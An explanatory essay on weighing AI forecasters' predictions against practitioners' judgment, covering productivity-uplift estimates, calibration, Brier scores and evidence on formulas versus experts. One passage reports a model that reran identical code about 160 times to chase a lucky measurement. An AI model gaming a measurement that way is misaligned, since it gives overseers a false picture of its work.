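# When AI Forecasters Should Override Practitioners' Judgment

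## Two groups who predict AI progress, and why they disagree

Predictions about how fast AI will improve come mostly from two groups. Forecasters use an explicit method, such as a trend line, a simulation or the historical frequency of similar events (a base rate), and state their conclusions as dates or probabilities. Practitioners build, study or use AI systems and judge progress from that experience. Governments and companies rely on both groups when making plans, but the two often disagree. Planners must then choose one group's prediction or settle somewhere in between.

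A dispute from April 2026 is typical. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its technical staff estimated they were about four times as productive with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as with no AI. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt, who forecasts AI progress from outside the company, guessed with low confidence that the comparable figure was about 1.55. Greenblatt had not used the model, as Anthropic's staff had, but he had an explicit account of how extra labour speeds up AI progress. The staff could answer the survey without one. The question was still open in July, when Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, put the gain for Anthropic's researchers above 2x and colleagues disagreed.

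### The forecasters

Superforecasters are the best-known forecasters. The term comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran in the 2010s. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of online volunteers. Each year its leaders picked the most accurate 2% and put them on teams together, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The label now also covers people who did very well on a public site, Good Judgment Open. Superforecasters earned their record mostly on geopolitics.

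The superforecaster Dan Mayland describes a typical way of working in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The institute runs forecasting tournaments and expert panels. Asked what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide, Mayland first checked the question's wording for traps. He then started from the known share, 0.27% at the end of 2024, looked at how other technologies had spread, and settled on a doubling every year, which gives about 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. Finally he did what forecasters call a pre-mortem, imagining that the forecast had failed and asking why. The median forecast among experts on the same panel was 7.3% for 2027. Mayland suspects that they gave too little thought to regulators and factories, which hold back a technology's spread long after it works.

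Other forecasters build models of AI timelines. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within about a year. In an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, co-author Eli Lifland described a less mechanical process than the published appendices might suggest. The team forecast computing power early and used those numbers directly in the story. It forecast the arrival of superhuman AI late, when changing the date would have meant rewriting much of the scenario, so it mainly used those forecasts to write down reasoning it already had. The date began as the lead author's median, which rested on an intuition that AI systems were already very good at most things except long tasks. By publication, that median had moved later. The team kept 2027 because it was close to the single most likely year. That year can fall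 well before the median, the year by which the event has an even chance of having happened, because the slower possibilities extend far into the future.

Simple trend extrapolation doesn't need a team, but the forecaster still has to judge which stretch of the past to extrapolate. METR tracks the time horizon of AI systems, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the horizon at about 12 hours for the company's best public model of early 2026, with a doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months on the earlier trend. A year later, the horizon would be about 96 hours on the four-month trend and about 39 on the seven-month trend. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits to having often split the difference between a fast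 trend and a slow one in early 2025, but progress stayed on the fast one.

Forecasters also differ a lot from one another. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, noted that Samotsvety, Sempere's own forecasting group, expected more from AI than the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute had chosen for a survey on existential risk. Sempere also suggests that good general forecasters might expect slow AI progress because they have adapted to a long period of comparatively little technological change, when predicting no change was usually a good bet.

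### The practitioners

Staff at AI laboratories have the evidence that outsiders most want. They use models before release. Anthropic's researchers, for example, were answering a poll about Mythos Preview in March 2026, a month before the company published its report on the model. They also see how models fail. In one session that Anthropic describes, the model finished a piece of optimisation work and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code, to try for a lucky measurement. A benchmark score would show only the resulting record. Some of what staff know is confidential. Anthropic based its view that human research, not AI assistance, had produced its latest jump in capability mainly on interviews with the people involved, and it says it can substantiate little of this in public because the details are sensitive.

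Laboratory staff still disagree with one another. When Anthropic asked 18 of them whether Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, one said yes. Four more thought there was a 50% chance it would be able to after three more months of work on the software around the model.

Academic researchers know the methods as well as laboratory staff do, but mostly work with models that companies have already released. Surveys are the usual source for their views. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, the median date for human-level AI was 2061 in a survey reported in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023. The review leaves open whether researchers were responding to evidence or following an old habit of predicting human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Survey answers also depend on how the question is framed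 and who chooses to reply.

Forecasters expect faster progress than practitioners if we compare *AI 2027* with the practitioners' estimate of 2047, but in the dispute over Mythos Preview, practitioners expected faster progress. Because neither group is reliably more bullish, readers can't correct a prediction by adjusting it up or down based on which group made it.

Software developers and other technical workers outside the frontier laboratories tend to report smaller gains than Anthropic's staff did. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders, and found a median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. A gain in value differs from a gain in speed, because a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour may have saved days on a task they might never have bothered with otherwise.

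Company leaders' forecasts differ most from those of other groups. Leaders see results from their whole organisation, and they also raise money on what they say about the future. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) contrasts leaders' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029 with the forecasts of 339 experts, who on average gave a 23% chance that the world of 2030 would look most like the panel's "rapid" scenario. Within the panel, computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy gave surprisingly similar answers, with small differences that were rarely statistically significant. Individuals disagreed much more, so knowing an expert's field reveals little about their forecast. For example, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems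 in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

On the same mathematics question, Mayland had to weigh a claim by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said at the start of 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland let that remark influence his forecast more than anything else and gave 40% for 2030, about double the median of either the experts or the superforecasters. He gave 2% for 2027, because the institute that awards the prize waits at least two years after publication before recognising a solution. Both judgments look good now. In September 2026, within a few months of Hassabis's date, OpenAI, not DeepMind, published an AI system's solution to the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. The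 2027 question will still resolve "no" because of the waiting rule.

### Override, defer and pool

Mayland took Hassabis seriously without adopting Hassabis's date. How far he moved can be put as a number. Call the forecaster's estimate F, the practitioner's P, and the weight on the practitioner w, somewhere between 0 and 1:

final estimate = (1 − w) × F + w × P

To override the practitioner is to set w at 0 or very near it, so that the forecaster's figure stands. To defer is to set w at 1. To pool is to choose anything in between, and equal pooling means 0.5. With the two figures from April 2026, F is 1.55 and P is 4. Override gives 1.55, deference gives 4, and equal pooling gives about 2.8. (The arithmetic makes sense only if both people were estimating the same quantity, and in that dispute it is far from clear that they were.)

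Overriding a practitioner's judgment amounts to claiming that it adds nothing to the forecaster's method. But a practitioner can be less accurate than the forecaster and still know something the method leaves out.

Psychologists use the same scale to study how people take advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees somebody else's and may revise. The "weight of advice" is the distance the participant moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between the advice and the first estimate. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way even towards advisers whom the experimenters had presented as poor, 37% towards those with a neutral description and only 48% towards those presented as good. Bailey and colleagues note that averaging helps less when good advice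 looks bad or bad advice looks good.

An average can mislead here too. An average weight of 0.3 could come from ten people who each move three-tenths of the way toward the advice, or from seven who ignore it and three who adopt it fully. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats earlier researchers' warning about this problem. Similarly, anyone who claims to weigh forecasters against practitioners may actually be overriding the practitioners on some days and deferring to them on others.

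### Scoring a probability

A sensible choice of w depends on who has been right before, which we can judge only if the predictions can be scored. Forecasters therefore prefer probabilities to plain statements. Mayland, for example, answered the Millennium Prize question with 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, and 80% by 2040. A single outcome cannot refute a 40% forecast, since events with that probability happen two times in five, so judging a forecaster's accuracy takes many forecasts.

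Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster says 80% on fifty questions and forty of the events occur, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. If only thirty occur, the forecaster is overconfident. But calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. If 30% of the questions in a set resolve "yes", someone who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which ones will resolve "yes".

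The Brier score also rewards telling the questions apart. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, and lower is better. Say 80% and see the event happen, and the score is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. Say 80% and see it fail to happen, and the score is 0.8 squared, or 0.64. Answering 50% to everything earns 0.25 every time. (The original version, which the Good Judgment Project used, adds the gap for "yes" to the gap for "no" and so comes out twice as large. Scores from different studies are not always on the same scale.)

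Meaningful differences on this scale look small. On one set of questions in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the median forecast of a group of superforecasters scored 0.111 and the median of a public survey scored 0.145. A calibrated person who was equally sure of every answer would get those scores by being about 87% and 82% sure, respectively. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that AI systems now forecast about as well as professional human forecasters on this sort of test. AI systems could therefore be a third source of predictions, though *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that they too keep underestimating AI.

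A forecaster's score means little without the score a simple rule would have earned on the same questions. The two usual rules, called naive baselines, are "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues". The first is harder to beat than it looks. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening in any year. A forecaster who correctly says 2% scores 0.0004 in each quiet year, while the no-change rule, which amounts to a forecast of 0%, scores a perfect 0. After 49 quiet years, the rule has the better record. If the catastrophe happens in the fiftieth year, the rule scores 1 for that year and the forecaster scores 0.96. The forecaster's total over the 50 years is then 0.98, slightly better than the rule's total of 1.

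Something similar happened in a 2022 tournament of 169 superforecasters and domain experts (people the organisers chose for their knowledge of a subject, not their forecasting record). When the first 38 questions resolved, the typical participant had not beaten either rule. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that barely changed.

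Measures of AI capability do change, so the two baselines differ for them. For METR's time horizon a year after early 2026, "nothing changes" gives 12 hours, while the trend of doubling every four months gives 96. If the true figure turned out to be 90 hours, a forecast of 40 would look very good compared with the first baseline and poor compared with the second.

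## Checking that both sides are answering the same question

Comparing a forecaster's record with a practitioner's makes sense only if they predicted the same thing, and in disputes about AI they often didn't. So the first step is to restate both claims as predictions of the same quantity, for the same date and under the same conditions. Sometimes the disagreement then disappears, but more often it shrinks or turns out to rest on an assumption that neither side stated.

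A pilot survey by METR (2025) gives an example of a well-specified question. METR asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to suppose that AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and to give the probability that AI progress would then become more than three times as fast. METR explained that this meant every year would bring as much improvement as the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. Someone who thinks 2027 is far too early can still answer, because the question is only about what would follow.

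### Four meanings of uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI tools speed up or increase people's work, and the April 2026 dispute over Anthropic's staff turned on what that factor measures. The staff reported about 4x and Ryan Greenblatt guessed 1.55x, but Anthropic had not published the exact question or how long people spent answering it. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt lists four things that such a figure could mean:

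- Serial labour acceleration: imagine that everyone at the company worked X times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, but had no AI help. The uplift is the X at which the company would be indifferent between that and its present situation.
- Parallel labour acceleration: the same comparison, except that the company has X times as many people with similar skills and knowledge.
- Current-work acceleration: how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
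- Share of work done by AI, such as the proportion of code that AI writes.

Greenblatt's 1.55x is a serial figure. A parallel figure of the same size would be worth much less, because some research steps have to wait for others. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory. No number of extra engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements.

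Current-work acceleration can be far higher than serial acceleration because people do different work when AI makes it quick. Suppose that in a 40-hour week with AI, a researcher finishes tasks that would take 160 hours by hand, a current-work acceleration of 4x. But 100 of those 160 hours are for dashboards and extra checks that the researcher would never have made by hand, and each of those hours is worth a tenth of an hour of core work. The week then produced the equivalent of 70 hours of core work, compared with 40 without AI, so the serial acceleration is 1.75x. A practitioner could report 4x for this week and a forecaster could estimate 1.75x, and both would be honest.

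The share of work done by AI is even harder to convert into a speedup. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI does 90% of it without any supervision, the researcher's remaining work fills 55% of the original hours. The speedup is about 1.8x, although "AI does 90% of the coding" sounds more like 10x.

Greenblatt suspects that reasonably informed Anthropic employees who have thought about the serial question would answer closer to 1.5x than 4x. If so, much of the April dispute was about wording.

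### From faster staff to faster progress

Even an agreed labour figure doesn't tell us how much faster AI improves. Greenblatt converts one into the other in two steps, and the first gives the speed of research into better algorithms:

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour is the serial uplift, and compute is the computing power available for experiments, as a multiple of what it would otherwise be. Speeding up staff doesn't add chips, so compute stays at 1. With labour at 4, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast.

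The next step allows for progress that doesn't come from research. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster staff do not enlarge:

pace of progress = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3

So 4x labour gives about 1.75x progress, and Greenblatt's 1.55x gives about 1.2x. The labour figures differ by a factor of 2.6 and the progress figures by a factor of only 1.5. The smaller gap still matters, since Greenblatt wrote that confirming a 4x serial figure would bring the median date for fully automated coding forward by more than two years.

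The formula can also be used to find how much labour it would take to double the pace of progress. Research would have to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes about 5.3x labour. As Greenblatt understands it, the figure in the AI Futures Project's model would be about 8x. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40x if the observed 4x was a serial figure. Greenblatt's formula would give 40x if the exponent on labour were about 0.25.

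That exponent is the weakest part of the calculation. Greenblatt considers both 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. At 0.3, a compute shortage limits research so much that 4x labour yields only about 1.3x progress, and doubling progress would take about 21x labour. At 0.7, 4x labour yields about 2.1x progress, so progress would already have doubled.

### Starting from the amount of code

Kwa estimated labour uplift in July 2026 without relying on anyone's impression of their own productivity. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that coding had taken half of a researcher's time before AI and that AI had sped up nothing else:

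researcher uplift = (increase in code output)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This researcher uplift is the same quantity as Greenblatt's serial labour acceleration, so the two estimates are comparable.

The formula makes an assumption about how easily extra code can replace other work, but changing that assumption barely changes the estimated uplift. If code is a poor substitute, researchers soon have plenty of it and turn to other tasks. AI must then have made coding about 23 times as fast to raise code output eightfold, and the overall uplift is about 2.75x. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their time coding, so a speedup of about 4.8 times is enough, and the uplift is about 2.9x. A more realistic version, in which AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, gave 2.3x to 2.7x.

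All of this treats a line of code from 2026 as equal to one from 2023, and Kwa gives several reasons to doubt that:

- AI may write more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers' finished work was somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they were allowed to use AI. Adjusting for the middle of that range brings the uplift down to about 2x.
- Some of the new code is barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a web page for watching long-running jobs and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check.
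- Researchers may spend more time coding than is good for their research, because coding with AI is fun.

Kwa still settled on about 2.5x, partly because AI probably helps with other work too. If it made the non-coding half just 1.3 times as fast, 2.8x would become 3.2x. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush found an uplift of 2x plausible but thought Kwa was reading too much into one metric. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5x. Kwa's square-root rule turns that increase into an uplift of about 1.6x, close to Greenblatt's April guess of 1.55x. The gap between 2.8x and 1.55x could be explained by how much of Anthropic's new code is valuable, which Anthropic could check.

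Greenblatt's conversion puts the three labour figures on one scale. The last three columns show the pace of AI progress for each value of the labour exponent.

| Labour uplift | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x (Greenblatt) | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| 2.8x (Kwa, from code output) | 1.2x | 1.5x | 1.7x |
| 4x (Anthropic's staff, if they meant serial uplift) | 1.3x | 1.75x | 2.1x |

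Two people who agree on 4x can disagree more about progress than Greenblatt and Kwa do if they use different exponents. The staff's 4x with an exponent of 0.3 implies slower progress than Kwa's 2.8x with an exponent of 0.55.

The thresholds are also easy to confuse. Kwa expects research speed to double at about 3.5x labour. Greenblatt uses the same exponent but gives 5.3x, because that figure is for a doubling of all AI progress, including the part that comes from larger training runs. Anthropic's own threshold refers to "the overall pace of our AI progress", which sounds more like Greenblatt's quantity.

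Forecasters can also disagree when their figures look alike. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, estimates that AI's uplift to coding is 2x and cites a newer estimate by Greenblatt of 1.7x. But Greenblatt's number covers all AI research labour. If coding is half the job and AI helps with nothing else, a 2x uplift to coding is about 1.4x overall, which is below Greenblatt's estimate.

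### Dates with different conditions

In the same *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the AI Futures Project admitted it had been unclear about what its dates meant. Its supplementary materials implied that the dates allowed for non-technical delays, such as governments slowing AI down. In practice the team hadn't thought much about such delays, and some members had explicitly assumed there would be none. The dates now show when things would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible. A practitioner who expects regulation to slow AI may therefore give a later date without disputing anything in the Project's model.

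A forecast of a single year can also be either the most likely year, as in *AI 2027*, or the median. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, so comparing the scenario's 2027 with one of Kokotajlo's later medians overstates how much his view changed.

The wording of survey questions can also affect practitioners' forecasts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked other respondents the same question about every occupation, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 also produced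 gaps of more than 60 years.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers to the two questions differ. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to.

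The answer format also affected the forecasts. When respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, the answer was 17 years away. When they gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, the 50% point was 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weighted the two formats equally because nobody knows which is more accurate. Counted from the 2023 survey, the formats give dates of about 2040 and 2057, so a forecast five years earlier than 2047 is still within the range that the format alone can produce.

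Probability estimates for rare events are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

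The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) shows how a condition can get lost when people quote a date. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median year that experts gave for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050. But that date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Without the assumption, the year by which AGI has an even chance of arriving is later, probably in the late 2050s. The definition was also strict. The AI had to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts were also predicting when most panellists would agree that such a system existed, not when it would exist. Lab leaders who predict AGI within a few years may have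 a much weaker definition in mind.

### The LEAP question that needed correcting

Another LEAP question asked what percentage of the panellists, looking back, would choose each scenario as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. This wording led the institute to misreport the result. The panel's first report, by Murphy and colleagues, said that experts gave a 23% chance that the world would look most like the "rapid" scenario. After readers pointed out the error in late 2025, the institute changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

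The share of the panel expected to choose "rapid" is different from the probability of rapid progress. A panellist might think rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expect 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 10%, or 25%. Another panellist who thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, but expects those shares to be 60% and 10%, would also answer 25%. At least one respondent said afterwards that they had misread the question as asking for the probability of rapid progress, so the 23% probably mixes several kinds of answer.

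The institute asked for the expected vote because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but they can score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes. It also pointed out that its main findings rest on many other questions. A better survey would ask for both the chance of rapid progress and the expected vote. For now, the 23% can't represent the practitioner's view in a dispute with someone who gives a probability of rapid progress.

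### A checklist for restating a dispute

Any gap that remains after these steps is a real disagreement.

1. Name the quantity and what it is compared with. "Anthropic's pace of AI progress in spring 2026, as a multiple of its pace with the same chips and no AI help" will do. "Four times as productive" won't.
2. Convert both claims to that quantity with the same formula, then change the formula's uncertain inputs. If that moves the answers by more than the gap between the two sides, the dispute is really about the inputs.
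3. Fix the date. Say whether it is a most likely year or a median, and whether it assumes that the event will happen at all.
4. Write down the conditions, especially whether the claim is about what is technically feasible or what will actually happen.
5. Decide what evidence would settle the question and who would judge it, then ask both sides for a probability in identical words.

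## Judging what practitioners are in a position to know

If forecasters and practitioners still disagree after answering the same question, one group may know something the other doesn't. Hands-on experience makes people good judges of some claims about AI and poor judges of others, and they can't reliably tell which are which from how sure they feel.

### Where experience turns into skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent a career showing how intuitive judgment goes wrong, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied professionals, such as fire commanders, whose intuitions are often excellent. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, names two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The situation must offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next, and the professional must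 have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could spot a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Stock pickers don't have valid cues, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Long-range political forecasters also lack valid cues. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked experts' political forecasts for years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

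Confidence is a poor guide to which kind of judgment someone is making. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but his feeling of insight persisted.

Practitioners are also better at some parts of their job than others. An auditor may be very good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think this is true of most professions. People who get good feedback on short-term tasks can become overconfident about long-term ones, where feedback comes late and is hard to interpret.

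### Sorting claims about AI

A forecaster should judge a practitioner's claims one at a time. An engineer is well placed to know that a model fails at a task today, because they can run the task and see the result within minutes or hours, and have probably done so hundreds of times. But this knowledge goes out of date quickly. If time horizons double every four months, an impression formed a year ago comes from systems with about an eighth of today's horizon.

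Practitioners can also stop getting feedback without noticing. In his 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects a table to tip badly, pays it less attention and gets a small tip. Similarly, a programmer who decides that AI can't do a certain job may stop giving it that job, and so not notice when a new release can do it.

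"We could get the model to do this with three more months of work" is a harder case. Some of the Anthropic staff who judged whether Mythos Preview could replace a junior colleague gave answers of this kind. A team that has finished several three-month projects has had some feedback on its estimates, so its opinion deserves some weight, particularly if it wrote those estimates down.

The prediction "This obstacle will take ten years" fails both conditions. Nobody has watched dozens of ten-year obstacles in AI from beginning to end, and a researcher who makes such a prediction will find out only once whether it was right, after the field has changed. "We'll have human-level AI in two years" also fails, since nobody has seen human-level AI arrive. In both cases, the practitioner may still know a lot about the present, such as which methods researchers have tried and why those methods failed.

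Self-reported productivity sounds like a claim about today, but it compares this week with a week without AI that the speaker never had.

### How often formulas beat experts

A weak intuition could still be better than a weak model, so the forecaster also needs evidence on how the two compare. Psychologists have collected it since 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The predicted outcomes included success at university and whether offenders would reoffend. The formulas used only part of the information the judges had but were more accurate in almost every case.

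The largest review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), combined studies of human health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. Kahneman and Klein report that the formula won in 63 of the 136 studies, the experts won in 8, and the two did about equally well in 65. Someone who always chose the formula would therefore have lost accuracy in only about one study in 17.

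Dawes showed that even a crude formula can beat expert judges. At the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings of psychology students had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings teachers later gave the same students. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.) Dawes put each student's test score, college grades and a measure of how selective the college was on a common scale and added them with equal weights. The total had a correlation of 0.48 with the teachers' ratings. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, but equal weights also beat the average judge in the other four comparisons Dawes lists.

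Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors rated several features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, and gave each biopsy an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' ratings of the separate features did predict survival.

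Experts are also inconsistent. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg estimated how each of 29 clinicians typically weighted personality test scores when diagnosing patients, and turned each clinician's weights into a formula. Twenty-six of the formulas made better diagnoses than the clinicians they copied. The formulas used no information that the clinicians lacked, but they applied the same weights every time.

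These results suggest asking AI practitioners for the inputs to a forecast, which the formula can then combine. For example, a researcher at Anthropic is well placed to say what share of the working week is spent coding, which Kwa had to assume when estimating uplift from code output.

A formula can predict better than practitioners and still predict poorly. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania. Interviewers rated each prisoner's prospects, and none of their ratings correlated above 0.06 with outcomes in the first year after release. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and violations of prison rules reached 0.22. Overriding the interviewers would have been right, but nobody should have trusted the formula's predictions very far.

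### The broken leg

Meehl described a case in which an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula based on a professor's habits gives a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema on Friday. That morning, a colleague learns that the professor has broken a leg and is in a large plaster cast. The colleague should ignore the formula, because broken legs are so rare that it has no variable for them, while anyone would understand that the injury will probably keep the professor at home.

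Experts tend to see exceptions to a formula where there are none. Dawes and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave people a formula's output and let them adjust it. In the few settings that researchers had tried, the adjusted predictions were less accurate than the formula's. For example, participants had to pick which of two baseball players had won an award, and were told that the player on the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who didn't, apparently because they used the rule less. Both groups would have done better by following it every time.

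But some experts do have relevant information that the formula lacks. Dawes and colleagues know of a few medical studies in which doctors beat a formula, and in those the doctors had examined the patient and the formula had less information. In one, an intensive-care specialist predicted outcomes better than a standard scoring system. Other researchers later showed that a newer version of the system predicted who would survive to leave hospital better than doctors' judgment did. Dawes and colleagues therefore advise adding whatever the expert has noticed to the model, where its value can be checked.

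Most unreleased AI models don't qualify as broken legs. Laboratories always have better systems in testing than on sale, so a trend line drawn through past releases already allows for the next one. Suppose the best public model has a time horizon of 12 hours and the trend is a doubling every four months. If a researcher privately tests the model due in four months and finds a horizon of 24 hours, the result confirms the trend. If the horizon is 60 hours, the model represents more than nine months of normal progress in four, and the forecaster should revise the forecast.

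The same reasoning applies to a change in training method. Past progress came partly from new methods, so the trend already assumes new methods arriving at the usual rate. A new method counts as a broken leg only if it has already produced a measured gain well outside the usual range. Bad news has to meet the same standard. "Bigger training runs have stopped helping" is a broken leg if the practitioner has seen a large run fall far short of what the company expected, but not if they only feel that progress has slowed.

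Some of the facts that decide a forecast are about the forecasting question rather than the technology. For example, Mayland's 2% forecast for a Millennium Prize by 2027 was based on the prize's waiting rule.

To find out whether a practitioner's opinion rests on a specific fact or only a feeling, the forecaster can ask what the person saw and when. If the person held the same opinion before seeing it, the opinion doesn't rest on that fact. The forecaster should then check whether the model's data already include facts of this kind, and how much difference similar facts made in the past. The forecaster can also ask what everyone should see within three months if the practitioner is right, which gives early feedback on a long-range claim.

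Some skilled practitioners will do badly in this interview. The nurses couldn't explain how they recognised infections until researchers asked them about particular babies. Forecasters can likewise ask practitioners about the last few times a model surprised them. If no fact or incident emerges, a practitioner's feeling may still be some evidence about today's models where they have had feedback, but it is very weak evidence about the 2030s.

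### What happens when managers adjust a forecast

At companies that make or sell everyday goods, software forecasts the sales of each product, and managers routinely raise or lower the figure because of something they know, such as a coming promotion. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of the four, the managers' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering one.

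*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper on the project, reports the size of the errors. The figures below are the average gap between forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales, excluding the most extreme cases.

| Managers' decision | Error of the software's forecast | Error after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Three manufacturers, forecast raised | 29.1% | 39.6% |
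| Three manufacturers, forecast lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% |

Some very large errors inflate the average error for raised forecasts. When managers raised a forecast, the median error fell slightly at the manufacturers, from 20.2% to 17.6%, but doubled at the retailer.

Managers who raised forecasts were usually too optimistic. Sales fell below the raised forecast about 66% of the time at the manufacturers and 83% of the time at the retailer. The retailer's relatively small increases were in the right direction, meaning that sales exceeded the software's forecast, only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. Larger increases were in the right direction 61% of the time. Managers probably make large changes when they have definite news. When they have none, they may be reacting to chance, since people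 in experiments see patterns in random variation and adjust forecasts without any extra information.

A later analysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), was less favourable to the managers. It pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. It also found little evidence that managers made good use of information the software lacked, although large downward adjustments still tended to help.

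These managers worked in conditions that should favour practitioners. They made hundreds of forecasts a year, each a week or a month ahead, and soon learned the results. Someone who adjusts a forecast of AI in 2030 has had far less practice. The sales studies suggest ignoring small adjustments, such as "I'd put it a few months later", and looking closely at large ones that come with a reason.

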